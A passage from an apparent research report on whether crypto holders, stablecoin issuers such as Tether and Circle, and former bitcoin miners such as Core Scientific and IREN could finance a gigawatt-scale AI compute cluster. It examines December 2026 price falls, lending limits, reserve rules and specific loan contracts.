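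The second case is the best evidence that the market can absorb a large sale. On July 25, 2025, Galaxy, a US crypto financial company, announced that it had sold the coins for an investor who had owned them since bitcoin's early years. The proceeds would pay for about a quarter of Colossus 2, and the price barely moved. Outsiders don't know how Galaxy sold the coins. It may have found some buyers privately, which would have kept those coins out of the order books. Bitcoin was also worth about $118,000 then, and at the December 6 price the same coins would bring in less than $4 billion.

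A Coinbase strategist quoted by ABC News called November's fund outflow the largest monthly outflow since the funds began, which puts it above the roughly $3.6 billion of February 2025. These withdrawals are less useful as a test because, although they force the funds to sell bitcoin, investors also withdraw because the price is falling. According to Talos, a high inflation figure and expectations about interest rates were hurting both shares and crypto in mid-November.

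### The fall of December 2026

Bitcoin futures traded above $59,000 on the afternoon of Wednesday, December 2, according to ABC News. By early Sunday, bitcoin itself was at $43,137, 27% lower.

| Date | Bitcoin price |
| --- | --- |
| December 2, afternoon | Above $59,000 (futures) |
| December 3, low | $50,926 |
| December 4, morning | $51,955 (futures) |
| December 5, evening UTC | $43,230 |
| December 6, 00:39 UTC | $43,137 |

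The December 3 low comes from Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026), the December 5 price from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin and Major Crypto Assets Extend Dec. 5 Market Sell-Off* (2026), and the last price from Belov's *Bitcoin Realized Losses Hit $5 Billion in a Single Day* (2026). Bitcoin recovered to $46,506 later on December 6.

On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified US networks, and two other US cybersecurity bodies said in a joint statement that AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use, adding to the existing concern about quantum computers. They said this was not "an immediate and widespread threat." *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate"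 their move to quantum-resistant encryption and to remove several methods that the government has not approved, including some that cryptocurrencies use.

A bitcoin owner signs each transfer with a private key, and other computers check the signature against the matching public key. No known method on today's computers can work out the private key from the public one in a practical amount of time. A powerful enough quantum computer could, which would let its operator spend other people's coins. Coins whose public keys are already visible on the ledger are the most exposed.

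The NSA did not announce that anyone had broken these methods, and experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published work on a possible AI-assisted attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the agencies were referring to this work. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Coinbase's assessment, made before the NSA warning, that the work does not affect the signatures bitcoin uses or the kind developers are considering as a replacement.

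Even without a working attack, the price can fall if people doubt that bitcoin will upgrade in time. Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Tangermann's source that the price had become a "prediction market" on that question. No one can order an upgrade, so bitcoin's developers, miners and users have to agree on one.

Inquisitr reports that James Butterfill of the asset manager CoinShares attributed a significant part of the December 3 selling to these fears. The warning can't explain the whole decline, because bitcoin had already lost 23% in November. Belov reports realised losses of about $4 billion on December 3 and $5 billion on December 4, a two-day record. A realised loss is the drop in a coin's price between one move and the next, so these figures don't show how much sellers received.

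Owning a mixture of coins would not have reduced losses much. In the 24 hours to the evening of December 5, bitcoin fell 11%, ether 13%, Solana's coin 8% and Bitcoin Cash 20%.

A holder of 610,000 bitcoin had coins worth $36 billion on December 2 and $26.3 billion on December 6. At the standard price, the $9.7 billion difference would have paid for about 255 megawatts. A fall like this could leave a cluster unfinished if its buyer is paying for it over two years. Chips make up most of the cost and arrive late in construction, so a buyer who sells coins only as the bills come in keeps most of the price risk until near the end.

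The holder could avoid this by selling everything before construction starts, but would then have to keep the dollars somewhere for two years. Regulators could reach the money throughout that time if it were in a bank account or US government debt, and stablecoins could be frozen.

A holder could also hedge by selling perpetual futures, which are contracts that track bitcoin's price and never expire. The holder would gain on these contracts whenever the coins lost value. But a single trader would need a position about as large as the entire market. In mid-November, all open perpetual contracts on bitcoin were worth about $34 billion by Talos's count, or $41.6 billion according to EconoTimes. The trader would also have to trust the exchange to pay out after a crash.

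Discoveries by AI companies helped set off the December fall in cryptocurrency prices. If more capable models keep finding weaknesses in cryptography, bitcoin could lose value just when more people want to own an AI cluster.

### Borrowing against coins

A holder can also borrow against the coins. This avoids pushing the price down, usually postpones tax on any gain, and lets the holder benefit if the price rises.

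Lenders limit the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is the loan divided by the market value of the collateral. A lender might start at an LTV of 50%, demand more collateral or partial repayment at 65% (a margin call), and sell the coins at 80% (a liquidation). Terms differ, but limits like these are common in crypto lending.

To borrow $36 billion at 50% on December 2, the holder would have needed $72 billion of bitcoin. That is 1.22 million coins, or 6% of all that exist. The LTV would then have changed with the price:

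| Bitcoin price | Value of the collateral | LTV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $59,000 (December 2) | $72.0 billion | 50% |
| $50,926 (December 3 low) | $62.1 billion | 58% |
| $43,137 (December 6) | $52.6 billion | 68% |
| $36,900 | $45.0 billion | 80% |

The margin call would have come when bitcoin fell to about $45,400, within four days of taking out the loan. To get back to 50% on December 6, the borrower would have had to repay $9.7 billion or add another 449,000 coins. A borrower who had already spent the loan on chips would struggle to repay that much, and few people, if any, could add that many coins. Someone who had borrowed on the same terms in early 2026, at $97,000 per coin, would have lost the coins when the price fell to about $60,600.

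If the lender has to liquidate, it must quickly sell $36 billion of bitcoin into a volatile, falling market with few buyers. At 10% daily volatility, the formula gives a price impact of 17% even for a slow sale, which would use up most of the 20% cushion. A careful lender would therefore initially lend well below 50% of the collateral's value. At 25%, the borrower would need 2.44 million coins, about 12% of all bitcoin. The loan would also be 360 times as large as Bullish's $100 million facility for AI chips.

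Many borrowers can also hit their limits on the same day. On October 10, 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions within about 24 hours, according to the data company CoinGlass. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to a low of around $105,000. Most of these positions were bets on futures with borrowed money, not long-term loans against coins, but the mechanism is similar. A falling price triggers forced sales, which push the price down further and trigger more sales.

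Forced sales were much smaller in December 2026 than in October 2025, at just over $2.2 billion in the 24 hours that Inquisitr covered, even though bitcoin eventually fell further. Owners who didn't have to sell probably did much of the selling. A borrower can therefore face a margin call even when leverage elsewhere in the market is low.

### Where the buyers' dollars come from

To sell bitcoin for $36 billion, a holder needs buyers to supply $36 billion, because bitcoin's market value is not a stock of dollars set aside for its owners. Most buyers keep their dollars in banks. A typical buyer transfers money from a bank account to the exchange's bank account. After the trade, the exchange credits the money to the seller, who withdraws it by another bank transfer. The sale changes who owns the bank deposits, but the money stays in the banking system.

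Buying through a fund works much the same way, except that the investor's money goes through a broker. Paying in stablecoins only adds a step, because someone originally gave the issuer dollars for those tokens.

Selling $1 billion a day for 36 days would give the exchange and its bank plenty of time to ask who the seller was. The seller could spread the coins over many exchanges, but each would notice an unusually large customer.

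The money available to buy cryptocurrency was also shrinking before the December fall. In the mid-November week that Talos covered, investors withdrew $684 million from spot bitcoin funds and the supply of stablecoins fell by $2.15 billion.

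## What stablecoin issuers' accounts show they could spend

Stablecoin issuers don't have to find buyers for their coins, because their customers have already paid them in dollars. Tether, the largest issuer, had $191.45 billion of assets on September 30, 2026, nominally enough to pay for five frontier clusters. But it owed $183.50 billion, almost all of it to holders of its token, USDT. The remaining $7.95 billion, its surplus reserves, would have paid for about a fifth of a cluster, and falling prices have probably eliminated most of that surplus since.

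### Tether's balance sheet

Tether invests its customers' dollars, pays token holders no interest and keeps what the investments earn. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元* (2026) gives these figures from Tether's third-quarter report:

| Assets on September 30, 2026 | $ billion | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash, short-term deposits and similar assets | 139.58 | 72.9% |
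| Gold | 19.08 | 10.0% |
| Secured loans | 14.18 | 7.4% |
| Bitcoin | 8.37 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 10.24 | 5.3% |
| Total | 191.45 | 100% |

The "everything else" row is the total minus the other rows. Tether reported $3.9 billion of "other investments" a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Tether Releases Report Showing $6.8 Billion Excess Reserves*, so this row seems to have grown a lot.

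Tether had about $132.4 billion of direct and indirect exposure to US Treasuries. Most of this was in Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, and some was in reverse repurchase agreements, in which Tether lends cash, usually overnight, and takes Treasuries as security.

The $7.95 billion surplus is small compared with the riskier assets. The assets outside the top row total $51.9 billion, so a fall of about 15% in their value would wipe out the surplus. S&P Global Ratings kept USDT in its lowest category, "weak", on November 18 and calculated that riskier assets had risen from 24% to 28% of USDT in circulation within a year, according to Radar Digital's *Tether* (2026). Tether disputes S&P's method.

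Tether doesn't publish the names of the companies that take its secured loans. One past borrower is Celsius, a crypto lender that went bankrupt in 2022 and whose estate later sued Tether over the bitcoin Celsius had pledged. ForkLog reports that Tether settled those claims with its own capital. Secured lending is the easiest way for token holders' money to reach an AI company. The $14.2 billion in loans could pay for the site of a one-gigawatt cluster, excluding the chips, but Tether has already lent that money to others and would have to wait for repayment.

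### Why an issuer can't safely spend its reserves

Tether could buy a $38 billion cluster with its reserves without immediately becoming unable to pay redemptions. Its accounts would still balance on the day of the purchase, because a data center worth $38 billion would replace $38 billion of cash-like assets. The remaining $101.6 billion of cash-like assets would be enough to redeem more than half of all USDT.

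Depreciation would be the problem. About $26 billion of the price is for servers and networking, which would lose roughly $5 billion of value a year if they lasted five years. That would use up even September's surplus in about a year and a half. Tether could offset the loss by renting out the chips, but a cluster used to train its own models would earn nothing until those models made money.

Once the assets are worth less than the tokens, people who redeem early get a full dollar and those who wait may not. Holders therefore have a reason to redeem quickly, even if they think the shortfall is small. The issuer would have to sell the Treasuries first, so used chips would make up a growing share of the reserves backing the remaining tokens. Tether's terms allow it to delay redemptions when its reserves are illiquid, or to pay with reserve assets instead of dollars, but doing either would probably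 frighten holders more.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion belonging to Circle, the second-largest stablecoin issuer, or about 8% of the reserves for Circle's token, USDC. USDC fell below 90 cents over a weekend and recovered after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. A $38 billion cluster would be 20% of Tether's reserves, and no government would promise to buy it at cost.

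Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, says the company has the liquidity to meet redemptions of any size, according to InternetUA's *Tether отримала $1,5 млрд прибутку за ІІІ квартал* (2026). That claim is plausible only while Tether keeps most of its reserves in assets it can sell within days.

### The surplus at December prices

Tether's accounts valued its bitcoin at $8.37 billion in September, or $83,621 a coin, which implies it held about 100,100 coins. At the low of $43,137 early on December 6, those coins were worth $4.32 billion, $4.05 billion less than in September.

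The price of gold also fell. The reserves included 142.8 tonnes of gold, or about 4.59 million ounces, valued at $4,157 an ounce, according to FintecDaily's *Tether危险了？* (2026). Radar Digital reports a price of about $3,620 on November 23, which reduces the total by another $2.47 billion.

| $ billion | September 30 | Bitcoin at $43,137 | Bitcoin at $43,137, gold at $3,620 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
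| Bitcoin | 8.37 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| Gold | 19.08 | 19.08 | 16.61 |
| Other assets | 164.00 | 164.00 | 164.00 |
| Liabilities | 183.50 | 183.50 | 183.50 |
| Surplus | 7.95 | 3.90 | 1.43 |

If only bitcoin is revalued, the surplus is about a tenth of the cost of Colossus 2. If gold is revalued too, the surplus would pay for only 38 megawatts. If gold stayed at $3,620, the surplus would disappear once bitcoin fell to about $28,900.

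These are estimates, because Tether may have bought or sold assets since September. It has also earned more interest, perhaps $1.1 billion by December 6 if profits continued at the third-quarter rate and stayed in the company. But the $10.2 billion of other assets probably includes shares whose prices have fallen. A 14% drop in the total value of those other assets would eliminate the remaining $1.43 billion.

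The surplus has moved this much before, from $8.23 billion at the end of March 2026 to $4.11 billion at the end of June and $7.95 billion at the end of September. Ledger Insights' *Tether still has a $4 billion buffer* (2026) calculates that Tether lost about $4.2 billion overall in the second quarter despite an operating profit of $1.5 billion. Bitcoin and gold both fell around 14%, which Ledger Insights estimates cost Tether about $4 billion, including losses on related shares. That leaves about $1.5 billion of losses unexplained, and Tether did not answer Ledger Insights' question about them before publication.

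A company that had committed its March surplus to a construction contract would have been about $4 billion short by June.

### Attestations and audits

The September figures come from an attestation by the accounting firm BDO. In an attestation, accountants check figures that management has prepared for a particular date. These reports don't examine internal controls, the flow of transactions or the accounting processes behind the figures (Forkast, 2026). An audit covers a whole period, tests the records and ends with an opinion on the full financial statements.

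Tether's history shows why a reserve check on a single date can mislead. According to Sandmark's *KPMG Audited a Tether Entity That Was Not Every Holder's Counterparty* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, found that an accounting firm checked Tether's reserves on September 15, 2017, a date Tether had chosen. Bitfinex, an affiliated exchange, moved $382 million into a Tether account the same day. The CFTC also found that Tether's own accounts held too little money to cover the USDT in circulation on 573 of the 791 days it examined. Tether paid a $41 million penalty in 2021 without admitting or denying the findings.

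In August 2026 Tether announced its first full audit. *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026) quotes an email in which KPMG confirmed issuing an unqualified opinion, the best an auditor can give, on the accounts for 2025. This is much better evidence that the reserves existed than any earlier report. But Tether has not published the opinion or the accounts, so outsiders can't see who owes it money or what its other investments are.

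Tether's audited surplus at the end of 2025 was $6.8 billion, according to Sandmark, but Tether (2026) had reported $6.3 billion for that date in its own release. Different accounting rules might explain the gap, but outsiders can't tell without the notes to the accounts.

KPMG audited Tether International, the subsidiary that issues USDT. Its parent is an investment fund company, and the audit did not cover the whole group. The audit is therefore limited evidence of how much the group could spend on a cluster, because the group could most freely spend money it has already taken out of the issuer.

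### Profit compared with the cost of a gigawatt

Tether's operating profit was $1.5 billion in the third quarter and $4.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. This profit belongs to the company and its owners, unlike the reserves. The third-quarter profit would buy about 39 megawatts of computing capacity, including chips.

At that rate Tether would need more than six years to pay for a one-gigawatt cluster, and if chips last five years, the first ones would wear out before the last arrived. Other arrangements fit its income better:

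- Building the site for a tenant that brings its own chips costs $12 billion per gigawatt, or two years of profit.
- Renting a gigawatt for six months costs upwards of $4 billion, or about eight months of profit.
- Owning a gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year, which is more than Tether's yearly profit of $6 billion.

The profit depends on interest rates and on people continuing to hold USDT. On $139.6 billion of cash-like assets, a one-percentage-point change in rates changes annual interest income by about $1.4 billion. Each redeemed token reduces interest-earning assets by a dollar.

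Not all of this profit remains available to buy chips. Tether's reported surplus rose by $1.65 billion between the end of 2025 and September 2026, although its operating profit was $4.5 billion. Losses on gold and bitcoin probably account for part of the difference and payments to Tether's owners for the rest, but the published figures don't separate the two.

### Investments outside the reserves

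Tether (2026) states in its first-quarter release that its own investments belong to a separate arm, Tether Investments, which it funds with profits and excess capital. USDT holders have no claim on these investments. Any money for a cluster would most likely come from this arm.

Tether reported about $30 billion in combined excess reserves and free capital in its results for the third quarter of 2025, according to ForkLog. Subtracting that quarter's $6.8 billion in excess reserves leaves about $23 billion outside the reserves, or 60% of the cost of a gigawatt of AI compute. These figures are more than a year old, but they are the best indication of how much Tether holds outside its reserves.

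Tether could not quickly turn all of that into cash, partly because some of it is bitcoin. Ardoino said in November 2026 that Tether owned 150,000 coins, of which 50,000 were company investments. *Tether Says It Holds 150,000 Bitcoin* (Daodu, 2026) points out that Tether did not identify the addresses, so nobody can check. The 50,000 coins were worth about $3.9 billion at the time and $2.3 billion at the December 6 price of $46,506. Tether also buys gold with its interest income, according to a report by the investment bank Jefferies summarised in FintecDaily's *大买家撤了！“稳定币老大”Tether也开始卖黄金了* (2026). Tether doesn't disclose how much it buys.

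Tether also owns shares in listed companies. *Tether has about $4.8B in exposure to US stock markets* (Tomlin, 2026) identifies 13 such stakes from US regulatory filings, including just over half of Rumble, a video platform that has bought Northern Data, Tether's AI cloud company. Rumble's share price fell 69% between December 2024 and November 2026. Tether also has a stake in Twenty One Capital, which does little except hold 43,514 bitcoin. In November, Twenty One's shares were worth only about 57% of the value of those coins, so Tether would lose a lot by selling its stake.

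Some of the $4.8 billion in shares may already be part of the reserves, so it would be wrong to add the whole amount to the money outside them. Sandmark found that Tether moved one of these stakes, in a gold royalty company, into Tether International in March 2026.

Tether invests its own money in AI. In October 2026 it joined a $1.5 billion funding round for Tenstorrent, which designs AI chips, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Investments Joins Tenstorrent's $1.5 Billion AI Chip Round* (2026). But Tether supplied only part of that round, and even the full amount is far less than $38 billion.

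Tether could also raise money by selling shares. It discussed raising $15–20 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, which would have paid for up to half a gigawatt of compute. The Block's *Tether floats $5 billion raise after investor pushback* (2026) reports that Tether's advisers suggested raising $5 billion instead in February 2026, after investors resisted the valuation. PYMNTS's *Tether Sets 2-Week Deadline for $500 Billion Valuation Deal* reports that Ardoino denied Tether had cut back its plans and called the larger sums a hypothetical maximum.

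By March the sale was on hold until the audit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tether’s Landmark Fundraise on Hold as Crypto Giant Seeks Audit* (2026). By August the weak crypto market was another reason for delay. Selling to institutional investors would also bring Tether closer to regulated finance. Some of them had already refused to invest without an audit, and they would presumably ask what the money was for.

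### Circle

Circle is a US company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so it publishes audited accounts. It had about $75 billion of USDC in circulation at the end of 2025, roughly two fifths as much as Tether's USDT, but it keeps a much smaller part of the income than Tether does.

The main reason is Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, which helped to launch USDC. Coinbase receives the interest on USDC that customers keep on its platform and half of most of what remains. Circle's 2025 prospectus shows how the money divided in 2024:

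| Circle in 2024 | $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Interest and other income from reserves | 1,661 |
| Payments to Coinbase | 908 |
| Net income | 156 |

At that level of profit, Circle would need more than 240 years to pay for a gigawatt. Even if it kept all the interest and had no expenses, it would need 23 years.

Circle has little capital of its own to add. Its stock market listing in June 2025 raised about $1.1 billion, but roughly half went to selling shareholders. The company keeps its own money apart from the USDC reserves, which match the tokens and don't include a large surplus like Tether's. Circle could issue more shares, but it would then be raising money on a registered market like any other listed company.

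### Where the reserves sit

Treasury bills are electronic records in a system run by the Federal Reserve. Only banks and certain other institutions have accounts in that system, so everyone else, including a stablecoin issuer in El Salvador, owns Treasuries through a broker or custodian bank.

Tether uses Cantor Fitzgerald, a New York financial firm, for much of its Treasury portfolio. Most of Circle's reserves are in a money market fund that BlackRock manages, with the bank BNY as custodian. When either issuer sells Treasuries, the buyer pays dollars into a bank account. Reverse repurchase agreements also need a regulated firm as the counterparty.

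The US government can therefore reach almost three quarters of Tether's reserves through institutions that must obey US courts and sanctions. It wouldn't need to find Tether's executives or persuade El Salvador to act. Denying Tether access to the firms that hold its Treasuries would stop its redemptions and its income.

Tether keeps its gold in a vault in Switzerland, according to FintecDaily, and controls its bitcoin with private keys. These assets are harder for the US government to reach, but they still help back what Tether owes token holders.

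### Reserve rules in the United States and the European Union

The US GENIUS Act, which became law on July 18, 2025, requires a licensed issuer to hold at least one dollar of permitted reserves for each dollar of tokens. The main permitted assets are:

- cash and deposits at the Federal Reserve or insured banks
- Treasuries with no more than 93 days left to run
- overnight repurchase agreements on Treasuries
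- money market funds that hold only these assets

The list excludes gold, bitcoin, company shares, ordinary loans and AI chips. Issuers must also publish the composition of their reserves every month and have an accounting firm examine the report. With few exceptions, they can't pledge or reuse the reserves, so they can't borrow against them to build a data center.

The Act also limits the issuing company to issuing and redeeming tokens, managing reserves, holding customers' assets and carrying out supporting work. A licensed issuer therefore couldn't run an AI cluster as a side business, but it could pay its profits to a parent company, and the Act doesn't restrict how the parent spends them.

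These rules take effect on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after regulators issue final regulations, whichever is earlier. Regulators had until July 2026 to write the regulations, but at the end of October *Tether Made $1.5 Billion in Q3 and Doubled Its Reserve Cushion* (Daodu, 2026) still described federal rules as incoming.

USDT would fail the reserve test today. Even if every cash-like asset qualified, Tether would be about $44 billion short of the $183.5 billion it needs. Tether has chosen to offer a separate token in the United States, USAT, which is issued by Anchorage Digital Bank, a federally chartered bank. USAT had $17.6 million of reserves in its first report, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Issuer Tether Uses Deloitte for USAT Reserve Report* (2026).

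Foreign issuers can stay outside the licensing system, but they may lose access to US customers. From July 2028, US exchanges can't offer a foreign stablecoin unless the Treasury Department finds the rules in the issuer's home country comparable to US rules, and the issuer registers with a US bank regulator and keeps enough reserves in the United States for its customers there. Foreign issuers must also be able to obey US orders to freeze tokens.

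Since June 2024, the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has required issuers of dollar stablecoins to be authorised in the EU as banks or electronic money institutions. They must keep at least 30% of customers' money in bank accounts, or 60% if regulators classify the token as significant, and put the rest into safe, liquid assets in the same currency. Tether has not obtained this authorisation. 品傳媒 reports that Coinbase automatically converted its European customers' USDT into USDC.

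European law thus pushes a compliant issuer deeper into the banking system than the GENIUS Act does, because it makes bank deposits compulsory.

### How free an offshore issuer remains

The GENIUS Act controls who may sell a stablecoin to Americans, and MiCA controls who may offer one in the EU, but neither law stops Tether from spending its profits on AI. Tether is based in El Salvador, and if it accepts losing some customers in the US and EU, it can keep its reserve policy and pay its owners whatever it earns. It has few owners, who don't answer to public shareholders and already invest in AI companies and chip design.

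Tether also needs no lender. If it could turn all $23 billion of its 2025 free capital into cash and saved all its operating profit, it would have $38 billion after two and a half years. No other crypto company has publicly reported enough income to make such a plan conceivable. The plan would be extreme, though, because Tether would have to sell nearly everything else it has bought, and bitcoin has lost more than half its value since Tether reported that capital.

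Tether's profit is vulnerable to the US government because most of its income is interest on Treasuries, paid through US institutions. If the government objected to the cluster, it could target that income without seizing chips or buildings. Tether could reduce the risk by moving its reserves into gold and bitcoin, but neither pays interest, so it would lose the profit it planned to spend on the cluster.

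## What loan documents and contracts show about Core Scientific and IREN

Bitcoin miners have land with large power connections, which Tether lacks, but they have much less money than Tether. Two miners, Core Scientific and IREN, now earn most of their revenue from AI. They raised most of the outside money for this shift from banks, investment funds, securities markets and their own customers. Crypto-native lenders had financed their mining machines a few years earlier, and those loans went badly.

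Core Scientific, a US company, offers hosting, so its tenant supplies the chips. IREN, an Australian company called Iris Energy until 2024, runs an AI cloud, so it has to buy the chips itself.

### Machine loans before 2023

For years, miners borrowed against their machines, their bitcoin or their general finances, often at high interest rates, according to The Energy Mag's *IREN Secures $3.6B Financing for Microsoft GPU AI Buildout at ~5.9% Cost*. Repayment depended on mining revenue, which, apart from fees, roughly follows this formula:

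daily revenue ≈ (miner's computing power / all miners' computing power) × new coins per day × bitcoin price

In late 2025 Core Scientific had 16.3 of the network's 1,103 exahashes per second (an exahash is a quintillion guesses), according to Blockspace's *Core Scientific releases Q3 2025 earnings, reports 45% boost to AI revenue*. Its share, about 1.5%, came to about 6.65 of the roughly 450 new coins the network creates each day. Those coins would bring in $645,000 a day at the early 2026 price of $97,000 but only $309,000 at the December 6 price of $46,506, while the loan payments would be the same at either price.

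The collateral doesn't protect the lender much, because mining machines are worth less when mining earns less. A lender that holds the borrower's bitcoin as extra security has the same problem.

In 2022, bitcoin fell below $17,000 from a high of nearly $69,000 a year earlier. Two IREN subsidiaries owed about $104 million on loans for mining machines from NYDIG, a New York firm that provides financial services for bitcoin. By November the machines were earning about $2 million a month in gross profit, while the monthly loan payments were $7 million. The subsidiaries defaulted. IREN had not guaranteed the loans, so NYDIG could take the machines but had no direct claim on the rest of the company. After a long court fight, IREN paid $20 million in 2025 to settle.

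Core Scientific warned in October 2022 that it would stop paying some of its lenders. It had 24 bitcoin left, down from 1,051 a month earlier, and it filed for bankruptcy on December 21. It later agreed to give NYDIG 27,403 mining machines to cancel a $38.6 million debt, or about $1,400 of debt per machine.

Core Scientific blamed its troubles partly on a dispute with Celsius, the crypto lender that also borrowed from Tether. Celsius owned mining machines and paid Core Scientific to house and power them. After Celsius went bankrupt in July 2022, it refused to pay the higher electricity costs that Core Scientific passed on. BlockFi, a crypto lender that had financed some of Core Scientific's machines, went bankrupt that November.

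The borrower, one of its largest customers and one of its lenders all failed within six months. They had different businesses, but all depended on crypto prices. An AI data center that borrowed from crypto-native lenders would be similarly exposed even if its tenant paid on time, because a lender in trouble might not deliver the rest of a construction loan.

The loans were also tiny by AI standards. The $104 million that IREN's subsidiaries owed NYDIG is 0.3% of the price of a frontier cluster. The loans paid for machines that can only mine bitcoin, so an AI tenant could not use anything the lenders had financed.

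### Core Scientific's contracts with CoreWeave

Core Scientific left bankruptcy in January 2024. In June it signed 12-year hosting contracts for about 200 megawatts with CoreWeave, a US AI cloud company. Later contracts raised the total to about 590 megawatts.

Under the June 2024 contracts, CoreWeave agreed to pay for converting Core Scientific's buildings as well as for its own chips. Core Scientific would repay part of the conversion cost by reducing CoreWeave's hosting fees, by at most half in any month. CoreWeave was in effect lending money to Core Scientific, which had just left bankruptcy and for which a bank loan would probably have been more expensive and harder to get.

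Core Scientific contributed the sites and their electricity. Blockspace reports that it cut its own mining by 20% over the year to fall 2025 because it was moving power to AI. The change in revenue came soon afterwards:

| $ million | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting for AI | 15.0 | 215.4 |
| Mining for itself | 57.4 | 12.3 |
| Other, mainly hosting other owners' mining machines | 8.7 | 5.2 |
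| Total | 81.1 | 232.9 |

The 2025 mining figures come from Core Scientific, and the 2026 hosting revenue and total come from NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company expects to stop mining altogether by the end of 2026, though management gave that date only on a call with investors.

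At the end of September 2026, Core Scientific was billing CoreWeave for 485 megawatts, which brings in more than $700 million a year, or about $1.4 million per megawatt. At Epoch AI's standard price of $12 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing equipment, 485 megawatts of new data centers would cost $5.8 billion, or about eight years of this revenue before expenses. Core Scientific probably spent less because it already had the land and power and CoreWeave paid for much of the conversion, but a host still needs a tenant that will pay in advance or lenders that will wait years to be repaid.

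### Core Scientific's borrowing

Core Scientific spent $985.1 million on construction and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC. CoreWeave may be paying for some of that work. Core Scientific's adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, was $133.6 million. At that rate, the quarter's spending equals more than seven quarters of earnings.

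The company also reported a net profit of $1.18 billion, but this came from a non-cash change in the accounting value of warrants, which are rights to buy its shares.

Debt has to fill much of the gap. Core Scientific owed about $4.3 billion in long-term debt by Ehsan's count, more than its stock market value of $3.78 billion on November 6. In November it also obtained a $1.125 billion loan from Morgan Stanley, at an interest rate 3.5 percentage points above the benchmark. The loan would cover a little over three months of spending at the recent pace.

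A bank supplies the money for a site built with this loan, and rent from AI customers repays it. As with TeraWulf's data center, crypto earnings don't pay for the site.

### Dependence on one tenant

CoreWeave rents every megawatt that Core Scientific bills for AI. Core Scientific is the more dependent of the two, because its 590 megawatts are about a sixth of the 3.7 gigawatts of power that CoreWeave has under contract.

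CoreWeave has large debts of its own. In the third quarter of 2026 it paid $846 million in interest on revenue of $3.66 billion, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Its free cash flow was negative $7.5 billion. Customers paid it $2.1 billion in advance, more than its operating cash flow, and it expects another $9 billion in prepayments. The rent CoreWeave pays Core Scientific therefore depends on CoreWeave's own customers and lenders, and trouble at CoreWeave would quickly affect Core Scientific's lenders.

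In July 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy its landlord, Core Scientific, for shares then worth about $9 billion. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal in a vote that Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) dates to October 30. The offer was 0.1235 of a CoreWeave share for each Core Scientific share, with no protection if CoreWeave's price fell. At the prices Ehsan gives for November 6, 2026, it would have been worth about $5.70 per Core Scientific share, less than half the actual price of $11.76.

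Core Scientific has since signed a second tenant, the AI chip designer AMD. According to Core Scientific (2026), AMD signed 15-year leases for about 530 megawatts at five sites, starting in 2027, with potential revenue of more than $14 billion. If both tenants take all the capacity they have signed for, CoreWeave's share of leased capacity will fall from 100% to a little over half.

AMD will also pay more rent, about $1.8 million per megawatt a year, compared with roughly $1.4 million from CoreWeave. The higher rent may compensate Core Scientific for paying more of the construction cost, or it may reflect a greater shortage of powered sites in 2026.

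### IREN's contract with Microsoft

IREN (2025) announced in November 2025 that Microsoft would pay about $9.7 billion over five years to use Nvidia chips at IREN's campus in Childress, Texas. The chips will go into four new buildings with a total of 200 megawatts of IT power. IREN would earn about $9.7 million per megawatt a year, almost seven times what Core Scientific gets from CoreWeave, because IREN's price includes the chips.

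IREN agreed to buy those chips and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion, or $29 billion per gigawatt. That is somewhat above Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, but IREN's price also includes software, licenses and installation, so the two are reasonably close. The contract is a useful check on Epoch AI's figure because it shows what one buyer agreed to pay.

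Microsoft agreed to pay 20% of the contract in advance. A subsidiary of IREN then borrowed about $3.6 billion, in two parts. With both, the chip bill divides as follows:

| Source | $ billion | Share of the chip bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's prepayment (20% of $9.7 billion) | 1.94 | 33% |
| Term loan | 1.5 | 26% |
| Notes | 2.1 | 36% |
| IREN's own money | 0.26 | 4% |
| Total | 5.8 | 100% |

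The first three rows cover 96% of the $5.8 billion equipment bill, the same share IREN (2026) gives. IREN needed only about $260 million of its own money.

The buildings are a separate expense and would cost about $2.4 billion for a 200-megawatt site at Epoch AI's rate. IREN has paid for its data centers in cash and has not pledged them to lenders, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026). If chips and buildings together cost $8.2 billion, Microsoft and the lenders supplied about two thirds, and IREN had to find the remaining $2.7 billion or so elsewhere.

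### How the $3.6 billion loan works

The borrower, a project company named IE US Hardware 3, signed the financing agreements on May 29, 2026, according to IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026). Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase arranged the term loan, whose interest rate is 2.25 percentage points above an overnight borrowing benchmark. The notes pay a fixed 5.96%. Both must be repaid by the end of 2031, or earlier if Microsoft finishes paying for the service before then.

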